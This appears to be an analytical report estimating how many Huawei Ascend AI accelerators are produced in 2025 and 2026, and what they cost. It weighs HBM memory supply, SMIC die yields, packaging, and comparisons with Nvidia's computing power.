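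A Shenzhen broker told The Information that a unit of HBM3E now cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. A 24 GB stack would cost only $360 at Epoch AI's assumed price. If the distributors' prices have risen nearly as much, the same revenue represents far less memory, and the estimate of 80,000 accelerators is too high. But the estimate would also miss any smugglers who don't buy through those two distributors.

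The Information's report gives no shipment volumes and relies heavily on anonymous dealers. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020. Wang and colleagues had separately heard of Chinese companies getting HBM through foreign offices and partner companies, and of intermediaries shipping partly assembled products from which buyers could recover the memory. The trade therefore seems real, but its size is unknown.

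### Chinese-made HBM

CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is China's largest maker of DRAM, the computer memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that it used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect it to use nearly 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027. XMC, a smaller Chinese company, also makes HBM, and Epoch AI models its output as a tenth of CXMT's.

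CXMT has little commercial reason to expand HBM production quickly, because ordinary DRAM currently earns higher margins than HBM and gives more than three times as many bits per wafer. Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the prospectus for CXMT's share offering, though they expect government influence to push the company to make more.

HBM also has a yield problem. Wang and colleagues model 35% of CXMT's DRAM dies as good enough for an eight-layer HBM3 stack and 70% of the output as surviving stacking and packaging, for a combined yield of about 25%. Taller stacks are harder to make. If all the stacking and packaging losses came from adding layers, with the same risk for each layer, a 12-layer stack would survive 59% of the time and the combined yield would be about 20%.

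Epoch AI thinks the 96 GB version of the 950DT uses four eight-layer memory stacks, while the 144 GB version uses four with 12 layers. If so, the 96 GB version would suit what CXMT can make. It is probably not a salvaged 144 GB chip, because a 144 GB chip with one dead stack would have 108 GB and less bandwidth.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. In Epoch AI's 2026 model, CXMT and XMC supply enough HBM for 240,000 950DTs. The 950DT needs fewer but larger stacks than the 910C, so it is fairer to compare the forecasts in gigabytes. If CXMT's stacks held 16 GB each, 2 million would hold 32 million GB. At an 80% packaging yield, 240,000 accelerators with 96 GB each would take about 29 million GB. The close match only modestly supports either number, because Epoch AI uses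 SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's wafers.

Epoch AI's total for 2026 is much higher than SemiAnalysis's forecast because it includes other sources of memory:

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in Epoch AI's 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
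| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Recent news makes the 240,000 look optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reported that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026, but Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relayed a Korean report that this was unlikely. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) said CXMT expected to begin limited production of the newer HBM3E within two months. The yield was 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and the chips' performance in tests was closer to HBM3. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* said small-scale production had already begun, perhaps because it counted the samples CXMT was sending to customers.

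Either way, very few accelerators finished in 2026 will use this HBM3E. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to go from starting a memory wafer to finishing the accelerator, so any domestic HBM in this year's accelerators must come mostly from wafers that CXMT or XMC started by about July.

Huawei is nevertheless shipping 950DTs with memory it calls its own. Downing points out in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) that no Chinese maker produces HBM in volume yet and that the HBM Huawei uses has no named source. Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). A better design could make each stack faster, but a memory factory would still have to make and stack the DRAM.

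### How the 950PR avoids HBM

Half of the accelerators in Epoch AI's 2026 model are 950PRs, which probably use memory similar to LPDDR instead of HBM. Epoch AI also considers a custom design from CXMT possible. At the start of 2026, CXMT was already making LPDDR in large quantities but had almost no HBM to sell. The 750,000 figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, not from a count of finished chips.

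The 950PR has the same 128 GB of memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, 1.6 TB/s instead of 3.2. This matters most in decoding, because the chip has to reread the model's weights at each step. If the weights filled all 128 GB and the chip read all of them at every step, each step would take at least 80 milliseconds on the 950PR and 40 on the 910C. The 950PR could then manage at most 12.5 steps a second, however fast its compute dies were.

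Slow memory affects prefill less because the chip processes many words of the prompt each time it reads the weights, so it spends more of its time calculating. That is why Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT. Patel and colleagues had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Splitting the work between two chips answers part of that objection, but a data centre full of 950PRs would still need other chips with faster memory to produce answers quickly. The HBM shortage therefore limits how useful the 950PR is, though not how many Huawei can make.

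### The scarcest input sets the output

For the 910C, the relationship between dies, memory and packaging is:

finished accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ 2, memory stacks ÷ 8, packages the plants can assemble)

Suppose Huawei has 3 million good dies, 8 million memory stacks and enough packaging capacity for 2 million 910Cs. The dies would be enough for 1.5 million packages, but the memory for only 1 million. At a 75% packaging yield, Huawei would finish 750,000 accelerators. Doubling SMIC's die yield wouldn't change that number. Raising the packaging yield to 90% would increase it to 900,000, because fewer memory stacks would end up in failed packages. A better yield at the memory factory would also help, so CXMT's yield, not SMIC's, currently matters most for HBM-equipped Ascends.

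By the same rule, SMIC's yield may have mattered little to the older chips. The 910B has one compute die and 64 GB of memory, so it needs four 16 GB stacks per die, as the 910C does. Huawei's assumed 10.4 million stacks would be enough for 2.6 million dies. Estimates of its stock of TSMC-made dies run from 2 million to 2.9 million. The memory would run out before the TSMC dies did at the high end, and would leave enough for only 0.6 million SMIC dies at the low end. This comparison leaves out accelerators that Huawei built before it had the memory stockpile, which would have used up some of the TSMC dies and left more memory for SMIC's.

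Huawei's and Beijing's behaviour also suggests that memory is scarcer than compute dies. According to Stan, Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM for the coming Ascend 960DT. That would make little sense if Huawei expected to run out of compute dies first. Patel and colleagues point out that in trade talks China asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, but not to restore access to TSMC or lithography tools. This request is weaker evidence, because Beijing may have thought HBM was the easier concession to win.

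### When die yield would matter again

Die yield would become the limit if SMIC gave Ascend too few wafers. At an 80% packaging yield, the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's model would take about 2.7 million good dies. With about 143 dies per wafer, the yield SMIC needs depends on how many wafers it processes for the 950:

| Wafers a month for the Ascend 950 | Die yield needed to match the memory supply |
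|---|---|
| 3,000 | 52% |
| 5,000 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 16% |
| 20,000 | 8% |

At 5,000 wafers a month, raising the yield from 20% would add accelerators only until it reached 31%, when Huawei would run out of memory for them. At 10,000 wafers a month, a 20% yield would already produce more chips than Huawei has memory for. The yield needed to use all the memory would be lower if Epoch AI has overestimated Huawei's supply.

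If Huawei had a large new supply of HBM, each improvement in SMIC's yield would either produce more accelerators or free wafers for phones. Patel and colleagues estimated that without the memory limit, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would take at least 10 million good dies, even with no packaging losses. SMIC would need about 52,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield, or 26,000 at 40%. The higher figure is most of the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have that year. The memory could come from relaxed export controls, more smuggling, or eventually CXMT, which SemiAnalysis thinks could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half its wafers.

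Huawei could also reach the die limit sooner by using more compute silicon per gigabyte of memory, but so far it has done the opposite. The 910C has 128 GB for about 1,330 mm² of compute silicon, while even the smaller 950DT has 96 GB for about 800 mm², or 25% more memory per square millimetre. The move to smaller dies therefore reduced demand on SMIC more than demand on memory makers.

Epoch AI assumes that HBM will remain the limit through 2028, and treats its forecasts as upper bounds in case compute dies or packaging run short first. Packaging seems less likely to run short than compute dies, because China has large, experienced assembly companies such as JCET and Tongfu. But these companies also do some of the work of turning CXMT's wafers into HBM, so a rapid expansion of Chinese memory production would add to their workload.

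## How many Ascend accelerators Huawei makes

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend accelerators it makes. Outside estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to just over 800,000, and those for 2026 from 250,000 to "a few million". The estimates differ partly because people count different things, such as dies instead of accelerators, or what factories could make instead of what customers received.

The lowest figure for 2025 came from the US Commerce Department. The sources closest to Huawei were people familiar with its plans, who spoke to Bloomberg in September 2025 for an article that Gulf News republished as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The "few million" figure comes from another Bloomberg report, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quoted in a letter. That report covered the estimates behind Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200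 chip in China. For 2026, Epoch AI also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends.

| Estimate from | Year | Figure | Unit | Stage | Origin of the dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2024 | 507,000 | Accelerators | Shipments | TSMC and SMIC |
| Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Probably accelerators | Capacity | Not stated |
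| Huawei's plans, via Gulf News | 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs | Accelerators | Planned supply | All, including stock |
| Huawei's plans, via Gulf News | 2025 | Up to 1 million | Dies | Planned output | All, including stock |
| McGuire | 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 | Accelerators | Production scenarios | Not separated |
| Mizuho, via Saleem | 2025 | 700,000 or more | "Units" | Forecast | Not stated |
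| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Accelerators | Production | All |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Accelerators | Forecast shipments | TSMC and SMIC |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | About 2.5 million | Dies | Forecast output | SMIC only |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | Accelerators | Production with Chinese HBM only | All |
| Huawei's plans, via Gulf News | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies | Planned output | All, including stock |
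| McGuire | 2026 | 1 million or 2 million | Accelerators | Production scenarios | Not separated |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Accelerators | Production | All |
| Wall Street Journal, via Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Accelerators | Planned shipments | Not stated |
| US officials, via House Select Committee on the CCP | 2026 | "A few million" 910Cs | Accelerators | Capacity | Not stated |
| McGuire | 2027 | 2 million or 4 million | Accelerators | Production scenarios | Not separated |

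### What the Commerce Department's 200,000 covered

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the first, looser estimate. He estimated that China could probably make about 200,000 advanced chips of the kind that train AI or run smartphones, according to a Bloomberg passage quoted by Wccftech. The number can't include phone processors, because Huawei alone was selling tens of millions of phones with SMIC-made chips.

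Jeffrey Kessler, the department's under secretary for industry and security, was more precise at a House hearing on 12 June 2025. Zafar reports in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* that Representative Bill Huizenga asked whether the 200,000 referred to Huawei's chips or to all Chinese AI chips. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler's reply that Huawei's capacity to make Ascends in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000". He expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China.

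Kessler's answer therefore covers Ascend but not chips from Cambricon or other designers, and it gives an upper limit on capacity. He almost certainly meant finished accelerators, since Huawei's customers don't receive loose dies. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) nevertheless presented the limit as a forecast of "just 200,000", and McGuire describes the figure as the number of AI chips that all of China would make.

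Kessler's quoted answer doesn't make clear whether he was counting accelerators with TSMC-made dies. If he meant only chips made entirely in China, 200,000 is believable. At a 75% packaging yield, that many 910Cs would take about 533,000 good dies. At a 20% die yield, SMIC could make those from about 2,800 wafers a month, slightly fewer than it probably had left after making phone processors at the end of 2024.

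Kessler's figure of 200,000 is too low as a total for all Ascends. Gulf News reported that Huawei had told customers it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025 and was reserving about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. That makes about 300,000 before counting any 910Bs. Kessler's figure matches the number of 910Cs offered to customers, but there is no evidence that he took it from there.

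### Dies, accelerators and Huawei's plans

The 1.6 million dies in Huawei's reported plan for 2026 look like slightly more than the 1.5 million units forecast by Epoch AI. In fact they are enough for less than half as many accelerators. Huawei planned 600,000 910Cs with two dies each, and 100,000 of a new chip with four, which adds up to exactly 1.6 million dies in 700,000 accelerators. (The new chip seems to be what Huawei now calls the 950DT. Epoch AI gives the 950DT two compute dies, so Bloomberg's sources may have counted input/output dies as well, or described an earlier design.)

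The exact match also suggests that Huawei counted only dies that end up in finished accelerators, not those lost in packaging. By the same rule, 300,000 910Cs in 2025 would contain 600,000 of the planned 1 million dies. If the other 400,000 went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei would have made 700,000 accelerators. That matches the estimate of Mizuho analyst Vijay Rakesh, who wrote that the 910A, 910B and 910C together were "potentially at 700k+ units", as quoted by Saleem.

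Differences in what is counted explain much of the range of figures for 2025. The same plan can appear as 300,000 910Cs, 700,000 accelerators of all types or 1 million dies. Patel and colleagues' forecasts of 2.5 million dies from SMIC and 805,000 accelerators are also consistent, because they thought Huawei lacked the memory to use all the dies.

However, the estimates do disagree about the number of 910Cs. Patel and colleagues forecast 653,000 for 2025, more than twice the 300,000 in Huawei's reported plan. Their total of 805,000 accelerators would contain about 1.46 million dies, compared with at most 1 million for Huawei. They also disagree with the Commerce Department about SMIC, even if Kessler was counting only accelerators with SMIC dies. They called his limit of 200,000 accelerators "significantly off the mark". It implies roughly half a million dies, and their limit is five times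 that.

Huawei's revenue is another reason to reject 200,000 as a total. Its AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). If Huawei had sold only 200,000 chips, their average price would have been $37,500, nearly the $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far more powerful B300.

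The reported revenue could fit either Patel and colleagues' figure or Huawei's reported plan, so it doesn't show which was closer to actual output. Morgan Stanley's table listed the price of a 910B as 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000. If a 910C costs twice as much and Huawei keeps a third of the 910Cs, as its plan implied, Patel and colleagues' 805,000 accelerators would bring in about $7.2 billion, close to the reported revenue, while Huawei's plan would bring in about $5.6 billion. But if a 910C sold for about $23,500, Huawei's plan would fit the revenue just as well.

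Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 for 2025 isn't fully independent support for SemiAnalysis's 805,000, because it reuses SemiAnalysis's count of the memory that China stockpiled. In its detailed notes, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei built about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs between late 2024 and the end of 2025. The number of 910Cs is close to SemiAnalysis's 653,000, but the number of 910Bs is about twice SemiAnalysis's, over a slightly longer period.

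### The figure that moved from 2026 to 2025

McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, attributes a much lower estimate to SemiAnalysis. He writes that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 accelerators because it would not have enough memory. But the SemiAnalysis report published three months earlier forecast 805,000 accelerators for 2025. Its forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 2026 and assumed that Huawei would have only Chinese-made memory by then.

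The simplest explanation is that McGuire put the 2026 figure under the wrong year. The units of the 1.5 million figure also seem to have changed from accelerators to dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which is nearly 1.5 million accelerators but about 2.5 million dies. McGuire probably wasn't using another SemiAnalysis estimate, because both numbers closely match the September report.

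McGuire's median scenario has Huawei making 400,000 910Cs in 2025. His aggressive scenario has 800,000, which he mistakenly describes as double the highest public estimates. SemiAnalysis had already published 805,000, and Mizuho 700,000 or more, so the aggressive scenario was close to what several analysts expected. His argument that Huawei was far behind Nvidia doesn't depend on the mistake, since he tested it against the higher number too.

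### Epoch AI's model for 2026

Epoch AI bases its figure of 1.5 million on the memory available for each chip, except for the 950PR, for which it uses a press report of Huawei's plans.

| Accelerator | Units | Inputs from reports or outside estimates | Epoch AI's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Huawei's shipment plan | Huawei meets the plan and has enough non-HBM memory |
| 910C | 430,000 | 13 million HBM stacks reached China before the controls | Huawei got 80% of them; 80% packaging yield; how many it used by the end of 2025; how much smuggled HBM it got in 2025 |
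| 950DT with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's wafers | Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's; XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT; every chip is the 96 GB version |
| 950DT with smuggled HBM | 80,000 | Two distributors' published revenue | Unusually high revenue comes from smuggling; HBM costs $15 per GB; Huawei gets 80% |

The 950PR figure has the clearest source. In March 2026, two people told Reuters that Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 that year, in an article carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026). Customers had received samples in January, mass production was due to begin in April, and full shipments were to start in the second half of the year. The 750,000 figure is a target, and half of Epoch AI's total depends on Huawei meeting it. If Huawei shipped half as many 950PRs, the total would fall to about 1.1 million.

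The 950DT figure is much more sensitive to assumptions. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's HBM wafers as rates that CXMT reaches only at the end of each year, and applies its five-month lag from memory wafer to finished accelerator. Together, these choices cut the estimated output from Chinese HBM by about three-quarters, from nearly a million accelerators to 240,000. If Huawei put the same memory into the 144 GB version, it could make only 160,000.

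Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with the Wall Street Journal's 1.5 million. This isn't strong confirmation, because the newspaper was reporting Huawei's expectations and half of Epoch AI's total also comes from a Huawei plan. If Huawei was too optimistic about the 950PR, both numbers are too high.

The 1.5 million figure is at least five times what Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026, mostly because it includes 950PRs and accelerators built with the old memory stockpile. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign memory by the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had enough left for hundreds of thousands of 910Cs. Reported sales of 910Cs well into 2026 fit Epoch AI's estimate better.

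US officials used estimates of a "few million" 910Cs, which is higher still. That is close to the more than 5 million that Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make in 2026 if memory were unlimited. The figure isn't absurd as a measure of how many compute dies SMIC might be able to supply, but finishing that many accelerators would require several times more HBM than anyone has traced to Huawei.

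### From accelerators to computing power

A B300 is several times faster than a 950PR, but each adds only one to a count of accelerators. Epoch AI therefore converts each chip into H100-equivalents, dividing its peak arithmetic rate by that of Nvidia's H100. It uses the rate for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations per second. The 910C doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, where the H100 reaches 989 trillion operations per second.

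Both versions of the 950 perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so each counts as roughly 0.51 of an H100. The 910C reportedly performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts as about 0.81. The 1.07 million 950s in the model therefore equal about 540,000 H100s, and the 430,000 910Cs equal another 350,000. The total is about 890,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's published 880,000.

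The older 910C makes up 29% of the accelerators in the model but provides 39% of the computing power. Because Huawei is shifting to the weaker 950, computing power grows more slowly than the number of accelerators. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 accelerators for 2025 equals about 590,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's 2026 figures are 86% higher for the number of accelerators, but only about 50% higher for computing power.

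Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, mostly Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or 3.8% of Nvidia's. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each would be on average six to seven times as powerful, so its total computing power would be about 26 times Huawei's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's total would reach only 6% of Nvidia's.

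McGuire arrives at similar shares from different production figures:

| Scenario | Huawei's output | Huawei's approximate H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2025 | 400,000 910Cs | 320,000 | Under 3% |
| Aggressive, 2025 | 800,000 910Cs | 650,000 | About 5% |
| Median, 2026 | 500,000 910Cs and 500,000 950s | 660,000 | Under 3% |
| Aggressive, 2026 | 1 million 910Cs and 1 million 950s | 1.3 million | About 4% |
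| Median, 2027 | 2 million 950s | 1 million | About 1% |
| Aggressive, 2027 | 4 million 950s | 2 million | About 2% |

The H100-equivalents in this table use the conversion rates above, while the shares are McGuire's. In his aggressive scenario for 2026, Huawei makes a third more accelerators than Epoch AI expects, but its share is almost the same, partly because McGuire also assumes that Nvidia makes 6.75 million chips. Huawei's share falls in 2027, even though it makes twice as many accelerators, because all of them are 950s and Nvidia's new chips are much more powerful.

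Even if analysts' estimates of Huawei's output are off by a factor of two, Huawei is still far behind Nvidia in computing power. If Huawei made 3 million accelerators in 2026 with the same mix of chips, it would have less than 8% of Nvidia's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Chinese-made HBM would support about 1 million H100-equivalents from Huawei, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million.

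### What H100-equivalents leave out

A chip's peak rate is the most arithmetic it could do per second if data always arrived on time. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for memory, other chips or badly organised software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real position is somewhat worse than its peak figures suggest, because its programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

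In the best-known measurement, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire, compared with about 80% on paper. If all of Huawei's 2026 accelerators fell short by the same proportion, the 880,000 H100-equivalents would shrink to about 660,000, or 2.9% of Nvidia's total. This correction is rough because the 950 has a different design that is easier to program, and Nvidia's newest chips may also gain less over the H100 in practice than on paper.

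Huawei's share would be between 5 and 6% instead of 3.8% if measured by memory bandwidth. The 950DT's 4 TB/s is slightly more than an H100's. Together, the 1.5 million accelerators in Epoch AI's model have about as much bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s. Epoch AI's bandwidth figures imply that Nvidia's chips provide the equivalent of about 20 million H100s.

H100-equivalents also don't measure how well chips work together. Huawei connects 384 chips in its CloudMatrix system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's comparable rack, and Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei is most competitive. A CloudMatrix can outperform one of Nvidia's racks, but it uses more than five times as many chips. Good networking can help Huawei get more work out of the accelerators it has, but it doesn't increase the number it can make.

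### What the 2026 reports show so far

The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of 950PRs before the chip's release, and that its price rose 20% within weeks. Reuters reported that by about the end of April, Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026 from orders it had already received, most of them for the 950PR.

$12 billion spread over 1.5 million accelerators is $8,000 each, down from about $9,400 if Huawei sold 800,000 in 2025. A lower average makes sense because the range now includes so many chips without HBM. But Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT, and 320,000 of those would bring in $6.4 billion. The other 1.18 million would have to average only about $4,700, less than the reported price of the older 910B. Huawei may have received many more orders since April, or kept a large share of the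 chips for its own cloud. If neither is true, either the assumed price or the forecast of 1.5 million is too high.

The schedule is also demanding. If nearly all of the 750,000 950PRs ship in the second half of the year, Huawei will have to deliver about 125,000 a month. In 2025 it shipped an average of 67,000 Ascends of all kinds a month, by SemiAnalysis's count. But the 950PR entered mass production in March, slightly earlier than Reuters' sources had said it would.

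In September, Huawei admitted that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). This could mean either that it missed a target or that orders were well above 1.5 million. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that later that month Huawei chairman Eric Xu said Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though the company conceded that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect. Restrictions keep many of Nvidia's AI chips out of China, so Huawei could lead the market there with far fewer than 1.5 million.

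As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a count of the Ascends Huawei has shipped this year. The publicly known installations are too small to test the forecasts. The Shanghai cluster that opened in September has room for 1,024 950DTs, about 0.3% of the number in Epoch AI's model.

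## What low yield does to Ascend costs

SMIC has to process a whole wafer however many of its dies work, so the good dies carry the cost of the bad ones:

silicon cost per good die = wafer price ÷ good dies per wafer

Halving the yield doubles the cost of each good die. For the Ascend 910C, a drop from 40% to 20% probably adds more than a thousand dollars to the cost of making an accelerator that reportedly sells for about $15,000. That increase is too small to determine whether Huawei makes a profit on the chip. Low yield hurts Huawei more by reducing the number of accelerators it can sell.

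### What an SMIC wafer costs

No reliable price for an N+2 or N+3 wafer seems to be public. The closest available evidence is a February 2024 Financial Times report, reposted by Today in the Markets as *China on cusp of next-generation chip production despite US curbs*. Three people close to Chinese chip companies said SMIC had to charge 40 to 50% more than TSMC for "products" from its 5nm and 7nm processes. If TSMC charges $10,000 for a 7nm wafer, as assumed earlier, SMIC's price would be $14,000 to $15,000.

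That assumes "products" means wafers. Suppose SMIC's yield was a third of TSMC's, close to what the newspaper reported. With a 50% premium on wafers, a good SMIC die would cost 4.5 times as much as a TSMC one. But if the 50% premium applied to good dies, SMIC would earn half as much per wafer as TSMC even though its process has more steps, and somebody would have to cover the difference.

Later reports add little. Kiwoom Securities' forecast of a 50% premium at 5nm may only repeat the newspaper's figure. Engineers cited by Asia Times thought 5nm chips could cost several times as much to make with DUV as with EUV, but gave no wafer price. SMIC raised some prices by about 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC raises wafer prices by about 10%*, but memory products led that increase.

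SMIC's sales provide a rough check. The Chinese news site Phoenix, in 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), calculated that SMIC earned an average of $1,008 per 200 mm-equivalent wafer in the third quarter of 2026. A 300 mm wafer counts as 2.25 of these, so the average is about $2,270. Most of SMIC's wafers carry much simpler chips, so its advanced wafers could easily cost several times the average. But they can't be both very expensive and very numerous:

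| Advanced wafers a month | Quarterly revenue at $15,000 each | Average left for every other 300 mm-equivalent wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $0.9 billion | $1,680 |
| 45,000 | $2.0 billion | $850 |
| 60,000 | $2.7 billion | $310 |

The bottom row is absurd, and the middle one looks too low for a year of shortages and rising prices. SMIC was probably either charging well under $15,000 a wafer or selling far fewer advanced wafers than the 60,000 a month that SemiAnalysis forecast as its 2026 capacity.

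SMIC earned only about $440 million from smartphone chips that quarter. At $15,000 a wafer, that would pay for fewer than 10,000 wafers a month, even if all of it came from Huawei's processors. Huawei's projected 2024 sales would have required at least 12,000 wafers a month for those processors. The comparison is loose, because Huawei's 2026 sales may differ and SMIC may count some of these chips in another category. Still, $15,000 seems more likely to be too high than too low.

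### The silicon in a 910C

At $15,000 a wafer and a 20% yield, SMIC gets 16 good dies for about $940 each. The two in a 910C cost $1,875. Only about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, so each working one also has to pay for a third of a failed one, which raises the silicon cost to $2,500. The table repeats the calculation for other yields and wafer prices:

| Wafer price | 20% yield | 40% yield | 60% yield |
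|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,670 | $830 | $560 |
| $15,000 | $2,500 | $1,250 | $830 |
| $20,000 | $3,330 | $1,670 | $1,110 |
| $30,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $1,670 |

Each further improvement in yield saves less. At $15,000 a wafer, raising yield from 20% to 40% saves $1,250 per accelerator, and raising it from 40% to 60% saves only about $420. Sam Wang, a consultant quoted by LaPedus, modelled yields for three Huawei chips on the 7nm-class process. The lowest was 25%, presumably for the large AI accelerator. At that yield, the silicon would cost $2,000 per accelerator.

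### What Huawei charges

Morgan Stanley's table, as described by Zafar, gives 50,000 yuan for a 910B and 110,000 yuan, or about $15,200, for a 910C. Zafar presents these figures as Huawei's cost per chip and the resulting revenue as SMIC's. That can't be right, because a wafer with 78 dies at 30% yield would then earn SMIC more than a million yuan, or about $160,000.

The bank was evidently forecasting sales of finished accelerators, so its prices are what customers pay. If Zafar's revenue forecast of 58.5 million yuan for 2025 should be in billions, it would cover 1.17 million 910Bs, exactly the output of 50,000 wafers at 78 dies per wafer and a 30% yield. (The same table lists 7,000 wafers a month, or 84,000 a year, but that may be the rate at the end of the year.) At 58.5 billion yuan, the forecast would be about $8.1 billion, which is close to the $7.5 billion that the Financial Times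 reported for Huawei's AI chips in 2025 but implausibly large as a share of SMIC's total revenue of $9.3 billion.

Prices for the 950 series are lower. Sources told Reuters in March 2026 that the 950PR would cost around 50,000 yuan ($6,900) and a version with HBM around 70,000 yuan ($9,700), according to BNN Bloomberg. The HBM version is apparently the 950DT. Epoch AI later found no authoritative price for the 950DT and assumed $20,000.

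### Memory and packaging beside the silicon

A 910C carries 128 GB of memory, which would cost $1,920 at the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes for HBM. Huawei hasn't published its packaging costs, so the next table uses an invented $1,000 for packaging and testing each unit, and a salvage value of zero for failed packages.

| Cost per working 910C | 20% yield | 40% yield | 60% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
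| Compute dies, at $15,000 a wafer | $2,500 | $1,250 | $830 |
| Memory | $2,560 | $2,560 | $2,560 |
| Packaging and testing | $1,330 | $1,330 | $1,330 |
| Total | about $6,400 | about $5,100 | about $4,700 |
| Share of a $15,200 price | 42% | 34% | 31% |

Doubling the die yield from 20% to 40% would cut the total cost by only a fifth. Raising the packaging yield from 75% to 90% would save almost as much, about $1,070, because Huawei would throw away fewer good dies and memory stacks.

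Silicon makes up a larger share of the price of the cheaper 950PR. N+3 wafers probably cost more than N+2 wafers, since Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 needs more aggressive multi-patterning. At an assumed $20,000 a wafer and the same packaging yield, the 950PR's two dies would cost about $980 (14% of the $6,900 price) at a 38% die yield and $1,860 (27%) at 20%. At 15%, the lowest yield Wang modelled for the 5nm-class process, they would cost about $2,500, more than a third of the price.

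For accelerators with smuggled HBM, memory can cost far more than the compute dies, and improvements at SMIC would not reduce that cost. At a Shenzhen broker's price of about $4,000 per unit of HBM3E, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000 before packaging losses. That exceeds the entire $9,700 price reported in March, and would leave little or no profit even at Epoch AI's figure of $20,000.

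### Did a 40% yield make Ascend profitable?

TrendForce, like Tsai and Li, cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that a yield of nearly 40% had made Huawei's Ascend production line profitable for the first time. CSIS disputes the 40% figure, but the profit claim can be tested separately.

Lower manufacturing cost is an unlikely explanation. With the memory cost, packaging cost and selling price used above, a 910C made at a 20% yield would lose money only if a wafer cost more than about $68,000. At that price, sales of 20,000 advanced wafers a month would exceed SMIC's actual revenue from all its products.

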